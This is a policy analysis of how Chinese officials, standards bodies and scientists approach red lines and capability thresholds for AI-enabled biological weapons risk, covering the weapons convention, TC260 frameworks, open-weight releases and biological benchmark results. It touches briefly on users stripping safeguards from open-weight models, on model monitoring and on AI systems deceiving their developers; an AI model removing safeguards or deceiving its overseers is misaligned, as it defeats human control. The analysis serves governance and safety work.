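# Chinese government and scientists' positions on red lines for AI-enabled biological risk

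## What would an international red line on AI and biology be, and who speaks for China?

Chinese officials, standards bodies and scientists have all warned that artificial intelligence could help people make biological weapons, but they differ about the remedy. Some ask developers to keep dangerous material out of training data, some want tests before a model's release, and some have called for an international agreement. Evidence that Beijing recognizes the risk does not show that it favors binding international limits on AI's biological capabilities, because a government can take the danger seriously and still refuse to let a treaty constrain its AI industry.

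China's position would matter to any international plan. China belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which has banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons since 1975. Chinese companies also publish the strongest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and proprietary models on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the top open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A proprietary American model had first reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

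The index measures general ability and should not be read as a measure of biological hazard. But if biological ability rises along with general ability, a limit that only American companies kept would delay the hazard by about three months. The limit would also be hard to restore once broken, because a developer cannot recall copies of a model after publishing its weights. When Moonshot announced the earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026, it planned to publish the weights within ten days. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that this would let other organizations host and modify the model themselves.

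### How AI bears on biological weapons

Biosecurity specialists worry about two kinds of AI system. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, learn from broad data and answer questions about almost anything. Specialists fear that these models will give good advice to people who lack training, so that more people could attempt a weapon. Biological design tools learn from data such as genetic sequences and protein structures, and they produce designs rather than explanations. They mostly help people who already have skill and a laboratory, so the concern is how dangerous the result could be. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, judged in 2026 that design tools apparently could not yet create or alter pathogens that would be dangerous at scale.

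A rule written for one kind of model may miss the other. Questioning a chatbot shows what it can explain, but that method is little help in judging a tool that outputs molecular designs. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), a set of twenty proposals that grew out of a dialogue among Chinese, American and other experts, covers both kinds and recommends that governments treat them separately. For design tools, it adds a risk assessment before anyone builds the model and raises the possibility of restricting access to the weights of models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. It also recommends testing models in combination with robotics and other tools, because a model that looks harmless alone may be harmful in an automated laboratory.

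### What the Biological Weapons Convention already bans

The BWC's parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons (Article I), never to help anyone else acquire them (Article III), and to take the measures necessary to prevent such work at home (Article IV). By September 2025 the treaty had 189 parties, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper from the treaty's secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit. Article I does not mention "use", but later conferences of the parties agreed that the ban includes it. The ban also covers every biological agent, including any invented in the future, as the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* notes. The treaty therefore already bans biological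 weapons made with AI's help.

The treaty has no verification procedures for states to check that others are keeping the agreement. It also has no inspectors or implementing organization. Its secretariat had a staff of three until the parties agreed in 2022 to add a fourth. Parties exchange yearly reports on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and biological defense programs, but as of September 2025 no more than 113 of them had ever reported for any one year. A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where China and the other four permanent members each hold a veto.

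Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have met in a working group since 2023 to strengthen the treaty, with compliance and verification among the group's seven topics. The group must agree on its report by consensus before a review conference in 2027. Only five days of negotiation remained after its August 2026 session, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). In a video message to the group on December 7, UN Secretary-General António Guterres complained that the treaty still offered no way to verify compliance and warned that AI was making biological weapons easier to obtain, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports.

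Even a perfectly verified BWC would not limit what an AI model can do, because the treaty restricts things according to their purpose. A dangerous pathogen is lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons program. By the same logic, a model built for drug discovery stays lawful however capable it becomes. A government that knowingly let a dangerous model circulate might be failing to take the "necessary" measures under Article IV, but the treaty doesn't define when a model counts as dangerous, and no standing body exists to decide.

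### Three meanings of "red line"

A red line in this debate is a capability or use of AI that proponents of the line say nobody should ever allow. People use the term for three different proposals.

The simplest red line would ban using AI to make a biological weapon. It would apply to people and governments, and would not require measuring any model. It would also add very little to BWC members' existing obligations, because the treaty already forbids making biological weapons by any means. China could endorse such a ban without changing anything its companies do.

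A capability threshold is more demanding. It is a measured level of ability at which a developer must restrict or withhold a model, whether or not anyone has misused it. Setting one requires someone to write a test, choose a score, decide who runs the test and say what happens to a model that exceeds the score. Open-weight models must be tested before release, for the reason already given. The burden falls on developers, and in China's case on an industry whose leading companies compete by giving their models' weights away.

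The phrase can also mean a treaty obligation, which legally binds states whatever its content. A treaty could contain a use ban, a threshold or both. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a petition launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, calls for an international agreement on verifiable red lines and for all advanced AI providers to be accountable to shared thresholds. The IPU, the international association of national parliaments, summarizes the petition as a demand for prohibitions on what an AI system may be "built or used to do", and a government could agree to limits on use without agreeing to limits on what is built.

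The World Economic Forum (2025) divides red lines differently, into unacceptable uses by people and unacceptable behaviors by AI systems. This division works well for cases such as a system copying itself without permission, but it is less useful in biology, where a system may do exactly what its user asked and the danger comes from the quality of the answer.

CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview about the campaign, outlines one route from a petition to a treaty. A UN scientific panel would define red lines that states can check, governments would consult through UN meetings, and a resolution or joint ministerial statement would then open negotiations. Signing a call for red lines comes before all of these steps and doesn't settle any of the terms.

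### Four levels of commitment

Statements about AI and biology vary in how much they oblige a state to do. Four levels cover most of them.

1. Naming the risk. A speaker says in public that AI could help people make biological weapons and promises nothing further. Guterres's warning in December 2026 is an example.
2. Voluntary guidance at home. A public body tells domestic companies what good practice looks like, with no penalty for ignoring it. China's AI Safety Governance Framework works this way. It "is not a binding regulatory document", as Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, put it.
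3. A political commitment with other states. Governments give each other their word, and breaking it costs them trust but violates no law. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed in this way to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, as reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).
4. A binding limit with verification. States accept a legal obligation and let others check that they keep it. The nearest model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an international organization that sends inspectors. No treaty does this for AI's biological capabilities.

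The BWC fits none of the four levels neatly, because it is legally binding but nobody verifies compliance. A Chinese proposal to deal with AI under the current BWC would therefore invoke treaty law but still fall short of the fourth level.

### Who can commit the Chinese state

Chinese law is fairly clear about who may bind the country. Article 11 of the Law on Foreign Relations, in the translation published by China Briefing (2023), makes the President the representative of the state. Article 12 gives the State Council, China's cabinet, the power to conclude treaties, and Article 14 gives the conduct of foreign affairs to the Foreign Ministry, according to China Daily's *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2023). A treaty that touches vital national interests in politics, security or the economy must also go to the Communist Party's Central Committee before it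 is concluded, according to a State Council summary of the 2022 treaty regulations. Ten types of treaty then need ratification by the Standing Committee of the national legislature. A binding limit on AI would very probably have to go through all of these steps.

Xi Jinping, as President and head of the Party, speaks for China with the highest authority, but what he says at a summit is a political commitment until it has gone through the treaty process. The same is true of statements by the Foreign Ministry's spokespeople and ambassadors, who give the official position. It also matters who is reporting Xi's words. In November 2026 Xi and President Trump agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That account came from the US Treasury Secretary,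 Scott Bessent, so it is second-hand evidence of a Chinese position. The September agreement on AI incidents is stronger evidence because both governments published a text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes the two texts side by side, and they match closely, except that the White House prefers the term "Super Intelligence".

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of AI services and, in Sheehan and Singer's judgment, the most powerful one. Its rules bind companies inside China, so a CAC rule on biological misuse would be a serious domestic commitment. But China would not be making a commitment to other states, and the CAC could rewrite the rule without consulting them. After its 2023 regulation of generative AI, which dealt mainly with politically sensitive content, the CAC did not hurry to issue new binding law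 and worked through technical frameworks instead, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

Those frameworks come from TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, which sits under the CAC. The third edition appeared on September 14, 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 wrote it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance. A TC260 document therefore shows what the CAC is willing to have said in public. It can also lead to formal standards. Sheehan and Singer note that standards for labeling AI-generated content followed from the first edition and took effect within about a year. They also conclude that the second edition is aimed mostly at a domestic audience and does not prepare for any particular international agreement.

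Some bodies below the regulators have ties to the state but cannot accept obligations on China's behalf. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, advises on policy and tests models. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) brings together arms-control specialists and calls itself non-governmental. Papers from either may show which ideas officials are willing to hear.

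It is harder to say whether the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) speaks for the government. It debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions. Its leaders claim government support, credibly in the researchers' view, but the exact relationship is unclear, and its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. This ambiguity suits the government, which is represented in talks on extreme risks without having to endorse everything CnAISDA says. Foreign negotiators should treat a CnAISDA statement as a sign of what the government tolerates, and wait for the Foreign Ministry before calling it policy.

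University scientists who sign joint statements speak for themselves, though some are very well connected. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has received a public letter of praise from Xi and helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where senior Chinese and Western scientists issue such statements. His Tsinghua colleague Xue Lan is an outside adviser to the State Council. Analysts disagree about how much influence this access gives them. Singer and colleagues think the group around CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership, and cite a speech by Xi as a hint of this. According to the Geopolitechs commentary, academic debate is intense but has limited effect on policy. Both could be right if scientists help decide which dangers official documents mention but have much less say over whether a rule becomes law.

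Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organization that reports on Chinese AI policy and tests models, speaks only for itself. It often works through Track II dialogues, which are talks between experts from different countries who do not represent their governments. The INHR recommendations came out of one such dialogue. Concordia endorsed them, as did a biosafety center at Tianjin University and a plant-science laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Academy is a state institution, but the laboratory's endorsement does not amount to official backing, since only that laboratory signed and members of the working group took part as individuals. On treaties, the group recommended only that governments "engage in international dialogues to investigate international agreements".

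## What does Chinese government guidance say about biological misuse of AI?

China's main official guidance on AI and biological weapons is the AI Safety Governance Framework, written by the standards committee TC260. The committee has published an edition every September since 2024 to carry out the government's Global AI Governance Initiative. It named biological weapons as a danger in the first edition and has since changed its explanation of how that danger could arise.

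### Three editions of the framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) places biological weapons under the misuse of dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications. TC260 warned that AI could endanger national, economic and public health security by "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" to make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons or missiles. That wording fits chatbots better than biological design tools.

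In response, TC260 proposed that developers, service providers and users exclude "sensitive data in high-risk fields" such as biological weapons from training data. It also proposed limiting AI services to what users need, removing features that people might abuse, and better tracing how customers use AI systems to prevent anyone from making weapons of mass destruction with them. TC260 did not specify which of the three groups should carry out each measure, though in practice only developers can filter training data. It also did not explain what makes biological data sensitive. Much of the information a weapon-maker would want is in the ordinary literature on vaccines and infectious disease, and removing all of it would leave a model of little use in medicine.

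*AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) reports that the government drafted version 2.0 with research organizations and leading companies and released it on September 15, 2025. In that version, TC260 warned that weapons knowledge in training data, combined with tools that let a model look things up, could help extremists and undermine existing control regimes.

The mention of retrieval shows a weakness in the 2024 remedy, because even a model trained on perfectly filtered data could find the missing material elsewhere. Developers would also need to control what the model may look up and what it may answer. The mention of control regimes suggests the problem is also international, since the BWC is presumably one of them.

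Version 2.0 also added a governing principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called this a "major leap", according to China Daily, because the aim was now to keep the technology under human control, not just to prevent risks. The principle is only loosely related to biological weapons, because a chatbot that helps an extremist as instructed is still under human control.

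The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) highlights automated cyberattacks, harm that spreads from networks into the physical world, and AI that improves itself faster than people can follow, but it does not mention biology. The framework's general principles matter more for biological risk. In 2024, TC260 promised timely action against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The 2026 version adds threats to human survival and development.

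The principles also contain a call to "actively study" consensus guidelines for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. This is narrower and more serious than version 1.0, in which TC260 wrote about international cooperation only in general terms, such as sharing best practices and building broad consensus. The passage does not define "catastrophic", though a pandemic caused by a weapon would obviously qualify. The call is only to study guidelines, which falls well short of negotiating limits, and even consensus guidelines could be voluntary. TC260 names the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted, as one place for international work on AI safety.

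Companies bear the main responsibility under version 3.0 and are to build safety into every stage of a product's life, from design to withdrawal, according to China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), which carries a report by the state broadcaster CCTV. Government departments are to improve the rules, standards and monitoring. Industry associations are to share information about incidents and draft their own standards, some of which may become national ones.

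Neither that report nor Xinhua's announcement of the new edition mentions biological weapons, but publicity doesn't reliably show what a bilingual document of about 130 pages contains. When a reporter asked about AI and biological weapons on September 15, the Foreign Ministry's spokesperson pointed to version 3.0 of the framework, published the day before, according to Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？外交部回应* (2026).

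### The regulator's own warning

The CAC had raised biology in milder terms two weeks earlier, at a press conference on September 1, 2026. Wang Lihong, a deputy director of its cybersecurity bureau, listed five kinds of AI risk. Under misuse, Wang said that AI had lowered the barrier to entering ethically risky fields such as biology and genetics, and that this could lead to breaches of research ethics. Guangming Online's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) gives the statement at length. Wang mentioned biology between harmful online content and job losses, and did not mention weapons or propose a remedy.

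The index of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists a September 10 newsletter headlined "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks", which apparently refers to this statement. "AIxBio" is specialists' shorthand for the intersection of AI and biology. The headline is fair, but readers who associate the term with biological weapons will think the warning was stronger than it was. TC260 had been much more explicit two years earlier. A regulator that treats the lower barrier as a research ethics issue may also rely on ethics committees to address it, and those committees have no power over an extremist working alone.

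Biology does not seem to rank high among the security leadership's public concerns about AI either. On September 13, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on six AI risks, reproduced in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). The headings cover political security, cyberattacks, espionage, technological monopoly, social governance and warfare. On cyberattacks, Chen named specific American models and described what they could do.

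In another of his five points, Wang accused certain countries of fabricating test reports on AI models to smear other countries' technology. This could matter for any future agreement, because a capability threshold depends on tests that all sides trust. If Chinese officials expect foreign evaluations to be propaganda, an American finding that a Chinese model had crossed a biological threshold would not persuade them to restrict it.

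### Voluntary guidance that regulators can use

Ng's *AI Policy in China* describes layers of Chinese AI policy, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. The framework is voluntary, but companies have reasons to follow it. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in a CCTV interview that regulators can use it as a yardstick for judging companies, and that a company that follows it may win more trust from customers (transcript in Chinese Press, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

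The guidance's effect on biological misuse depends on whether anyone tests models against it. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to write version 3.0, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. In the report that China National Radio carried, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical center under the CAC, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails, as well as testing for contaminated training data and hidden flaws in open-source components. Wang's comments suggest that the government has asked for safeguards but does not yet have a routine way to check whether they work.

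### The search for a biological threshold

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) came close to a capability threshold by proposing to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold" and to require protection throughout their life. But TC260 gave no number, and computing power is at best a rough guide to a model's biological capabilities. Version 3.0 grades risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. A chatbot could rank high on all three without anyone having tested what it can do in biology.

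Binding law, as far as its text is known, does not specifically address biological misuse of AI. The revised Cybersecurity Law includes a clause on AI, but the clause creates no obligations for developers and does not address particular kinds of misuse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The newsletter also describes TC260's September 2025 guideline on AI emergencies, which sets out how to classify, grade and respond to security incidents. The guideline applies only after something has gone wrong, and it does not explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models.

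A general AI law could contain a threshold, but nobody outside the government knows whether it will. The national legislature put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 without publishing an official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Academics have written their own drafts. One, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would create a dedicated AI regulator, place separate duties on developers of general-purpose models and require licenses for high-risk activities. Licensing would give a regulator legal power to refuse a dangerous model. A rival draft, the *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, opens with a general duty on developers, providers and users to prevent and control ethical risks.

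China could also address biological misuse of AI through biosecurity legislation that governs laboratory work. The Asia Centre for Health Security's *Emerging Biosecurity Landscape in China* (2026) reports that China has made significant progress in legislation, laboratory capacity and disease surveillance. It also finds that rapid work in synthetic biology, genomics and digital biology has created problems that need more integrated governance.

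The Chinese government can write rules based on what AI is able to do, as it has proposed to do in cybersecurity. In October 2026, two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). These categories are defined by capability, as a biological threshold would be. However, the controls cover exports and would not by themselves determine which models a company may release in China.

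A biological threshold may be most likely to appear first in technical standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that, by early 2025, China's plans for technical standards already included the risks of the most advanced models. A standard can set out a test in detail, and a regulator can later make it compulsory.

### What happens to the safeguards when the weights are public

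This guidance is hardest to apply to open-weight models. In version 3.0, TC260 acknowledges that people may remove, weaken or bypass these models' safety mechanisms, and that developers cannot update or repair every copy. It also criticizes closed models because their makers alone set the safety rules, outsiders can hardly audit them and users cannot adjust them. TC260 treats both openness and secrecy as sources of risk, and does not conclude that a sufficiently dangerous model should stay closed.

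Some of the 2024 measures work much less well once anyone can download a model. A company can trace a system's end use and limit its service while customers reach it through the company's servers, but largely cannot when they run it on their own machines. Filtering the training data holds up better, because users cannot unlock knowledge that a model never acquired. They can still train the model further on other data or connect it to the retrieval tools that worried TC260 in 2025. If Beijing wants to keep its companies' models open, filtering before release is the part of its guidance that most deserves a precise standard, but TC260's 2024 text contains only the phrase about sensitive data.

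In the CCTV interview about version 3.0, the interviewer said the framework draws "red lines" on downloading and using open models by listing forbidden conduct. In Chinese Press's transcript, the term means a ban on certain uses, which applies to people who download a model, not to developers deciding whether to publish it.

Chinese leaders have strong reasons to prefer the ban on uses. On July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Xi urged support for open-source development in a speech at China's main AI conference, The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports. In the speech, he also warned about the pace of AI. Graham Webster, in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in the open release of Kimi K3 or of two other leading Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM 5.2. Webster writes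 that open models have put Chinese technology into daily work around the world, and that they make China look generous while American companies keep even their older models closed. He adds that people who build on Chinese models may come to think better of China.

The official argument for openness appears in People's Daily's *China advances global AI governance in a comprehensive manner* (2026), which takes up a New York Times comparison between developing AI like nuclear weapons and developing it like nuclear energy. The nuclear-weapons path calls for strict control, while the nuclear-energy path treats the risks as manageable and favors openness and sharing. People's Daily argues that AI should be a public good for everyone. This is a serious argument for countries that cannot afford to train their own models, because limits on open release would leave them dependent on a few foreign companies.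 But most countries with civilian nuclear power accept international inspectors, so the comparison supports verification at least as well as openness.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for releasing models in tiers. Because release is irreversible, it says, a developer should open a model only with credible evidence that the risks are manageable. Most models would presumably meet this standard. A company would have to show that publishing a model's weights was safe before doing so, whereas current Chinese guidance allows publication unless somebody objects.

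One Chinese company has already moved some way toward this. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 on safety grounds. ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. Z.ai's concern was cyberattacks, not biology. Its protections included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. EconoTimes reports that the weights were public by October 22. Anyone who downloads them gets the trained refusals, but TC260 says users can remove safeguards of this kind. Screening and monitoring ordinarily run on a company's own servers and are not included in the weights.

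A delay of about two months gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get the model. It would do much less against a biological weapon, because nobody can protect a population against an unknown pathogen in two months. Applying Z.ai's caution to biological risk would therefore mean deciding whether to publish a model at all. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) cites analysts who said Chinese regulation might soon shift as open models caught up with the best closed ones. The export controls proposed in October did not bring that shift, and the title of Concordia AI's newsletter on them included the note "not the end of open weight".

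## What have Chinese scientists proposed, and what have they measured?

Chinese regulators have offered companies voluntary guidance on biological misuse. Some of China's best-known scientists have called for much stronger measures, including international audits and a ban on certain AI capabilities. Chinese researchers have also begun to measure how close current models come to enabling biological misuse, but they have not settled on a score at which a developer should withhold a model.

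### The Beijing statement of March 2024

The most demanding proposal came from the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), in Beijing on March 10 and 11, 2024. The Chinese and Western participants signed the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which lists five red lines. One is that no AI system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the two conventions that ban biological and chemical weapons.

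This red line restricts what a system can do, whatever its maker intended, so it goes beyond the BWC, which bans things according to their purpose. It is also vague, because the signatories did not define a substantial increase or choose a baseline, such as what a person could do with a search engine. The reference to the two conventions is odd because treaties bind states, so an AI system cannot breach one. The signatories probably meant that no system should help anyone breach them.

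They were more specific about enforcement. Governments would register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and would be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. A country would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that its regulations met global standards. Multilateral institutions would have enforcement mechanisms, and developers would have to demonstrate that their models stayed within the red lines. Together these measures amount to a binding limit with verification, the highest of the four levels of commitment. Denying market access would work best against companies that sell services abroad, and less well against free models, which a government would struggle to shut out once its citizens had downloaded them.

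About half of the signatories came from China, according to the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. They included Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Some worked in the industry the rules would govern, including Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, and Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), which delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights in 2026.

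On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company executives. The officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to the organizers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The announcement does not name the officials or specify which proposals they liked. An official could welcome international cooperation in general but still refuse to let foreigners audit Chinese regulations.

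### What the other meetings added

The first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, had called for coordinated global action to prevent unacceptable risks from uncontrolled AI development. In Venice in September 2024, participants signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). It would require developers to show national authorities that their systems will not cross the Beijing red lines, with closer scrutiny of any model that passes an "early-warning threshold". The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 was mainly about AI systems that deceive their developers, but participants also called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate verification, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

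Two months later, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* made a similar demand and listed engineered pandemics among the dangers. One of its three organizers was a research center at Berkeley whose founder, Stuart Russell, also helped found IDAIS. The two appeals therefore come partly from the same group of people.

A fifth meeting, in London in 2026, dealt with biology more directly. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua and others asked states to recognize AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat and to commit to coordinated prevention. They warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year and that biological misuse was not far behind. Their priorities included stronger safeguards on the most advanced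 models and better ways to evaluate them. States could meet the request for coordinated prevention with a political commitment, without accepting the audits and market penalties in the Beijing statement.

### Two statements on biology

Chinese experts have also signed two statements devoted to biological risk. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, published the first, the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, in July 2025. Its Chinese signatories included Yao, Zeng, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University's biosafety center.

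The signatories warned that AI could help unskilled attackers and increase the harm that skilled ones can do. They thought that AI-designed pathogens more dangerous than natural ones might be feasible within a few years if nobody developed sufficient guardrails. They also worried that AI could weaken defenses such as disease surveillance and medical treatments. They asked only that governments, companies, universities and others work together on "governance mechanisms, technical guardrails, and other approaches". They did not ask for a binding limit or name any capability that developers should withhold.

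The second statement, the *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, came out of a Track II dialogue between American and Chinese experts in Beijing in November 2025. Jaime Yassif of NTI and Dai Huaicheng, secretary-general of the Chinese arms-control association CACDA, chaired the dialogue and signed the statement. It makes seven requests to the international community. On AI, it asks for joint assessment of the risks and investment in technical guardrails.

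Only one of the seven requests is for a mandatory rule. Dai and Yassif want countries to require companies that supply laboratories with made-to-order DNA and other nucleic acids to screen both orders and customers. Each country would do this in line with its own laws and practices, so the rule would be binding domestically without becoming a treaty obligation. Screening has an advantage over limits on AI models because it applies when someone tries to turn a design into physical material, whichever model produced the design. It would still work after a developer had published a model's weights.

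The joint statement sets a red line for a type of organism rather than for AI systems. Dai and Yassif agreed that nobody should ever create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life, and called for national and international frameworks to guard against it. This suggests that Chinese arms-control specialists can accept an absolute prohibition in biology when its target is easy to define and there is no industry to protect, neither of which is true of AI models.

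### Yellow lines and red lines

Two of the same organizations have tried to turn red lines into a working procedure. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as an example for developers to follow. In the framework, a red line is an outcome nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model may be approaching one. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), the paper that guided this approach, describes the yellow line as a trigger for more rigorous testing, much like the early-warning threshold in the Venice statement, which two of the laboratory's researchers had signed.

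To place a model, evaluators consider what it can do, who might misuse it, and the setting in which people will use it, including any oversight. They then assign it to a zone:

- Green: the developer can release the model routinely and keep monitoring it.
- Yellow: the developer must strengthen the safeguards and control how people get access.
- Red: the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

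*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents" as one of its biological red lines. Unlike the Beijing statement's clause on designing weapons, this wording does not require the help to be substantial. Textbooks and good teachers also lower barriers a little, so evaluators still have to decide how much help is too much. The framework prescribes two existing benchmarks for this purpose, WMDP-Bio for hazardous knowledge and LAB-Bench for practical research skills. A high score on either is a reason for concern, but it does not establish that an amateur with the model could do something previously out of reach, which is what the red line is about.

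The laboratory applied the method to 18 models available by July 2025, eight of them Chinese, and published the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The biological tests covered troubleshooting of laboratory procedures, hazardous knowledge, and whether a model refused improper requests. No model crossed a red line in any area, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and it wanted detailed threat modeling before making any stronger claim.

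Thirteen of the 18 models were open-weight, so anyone could already download them. If they did belong in the yellow zone, it was too late for the framework's remedy of controlled deployment.

Concordia AI and Z.ai addressed this problem in November 2026 with the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the second edition of the Shanghai framework to models that anyone can download. It keeps the red lines, including the biological ones, but changes what developers should do in each risk zone. A developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model, for example by giving approved researchers access first, and should suspend the release of a model that crosses a red line. Under the framework, an open-weight model should also count as dangerous at a lower level of capability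 than a closed one, because its developer can neither monitor users nor withdraw the model.

This is the closest that a leading Chinese AI company has come to endorsing a biological capability threshold for its own kind of product. But Tse and colleagues give no number. They recommend an overall judgment that also considers how well society could withstand the harm, including whether DNA suppliers have to check orders. The same model could then be acceptable in one country and unacceptable in another. Published weights are available in both at once, so a cautious developer would have to judge by the least protected country. Tse and colleagues also accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model, which is workable for voluntary guidance, but an inspector checking compliance with a treaty would need a firmer standard.

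Their review of the technical evidence supports TC260's request for filtered training data. Filtering appears to be among the most durable defenses for open-weight models. The studies they cite found no loss of performance on unrelated tasks, but that finding does not cover medicine, which is closely related to the filtered material.

### Concordia AI's surveys and risk monitor

Concordia AI has surveyed Chinese AI safety research in its *State of AI Safety in China* reports since 2023, most recently in July 2026. The spring 2024 edition shows that biology was a small part of the field when IDAIS met in Beijing. It counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI, up from about six in the preceding period. Most of the interest was in alignment, or getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions. Biological misuse appeared in a few places, such as a Shanghai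 AI Laboratory benchmark with a category for biological and chemical harms. One study of how people might misuse scientific AI focused on chemistry. Industry associations had set up safety projects, but these dealt mainly with content and data security.

Since 2025 Concordia AI has also tested models itself. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform initially covered 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four areas of risk: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In each area, Concordia AI uses benchmarks to score a model's capability and safety, then derives a risk index from the two scores. A capable model gets a high index if its safeguards are weak and a lower one if it reliably refuses dangerous requests.

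Concordia AI's first monitoring report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest biological risk index had risen by 38 percent in a year. Four models outperformed human experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols, and two outperformed them on a test about cloning experiments. On a test of understanding DNA and protein sequences, the best model scored 71.5, while the experts scored 79.

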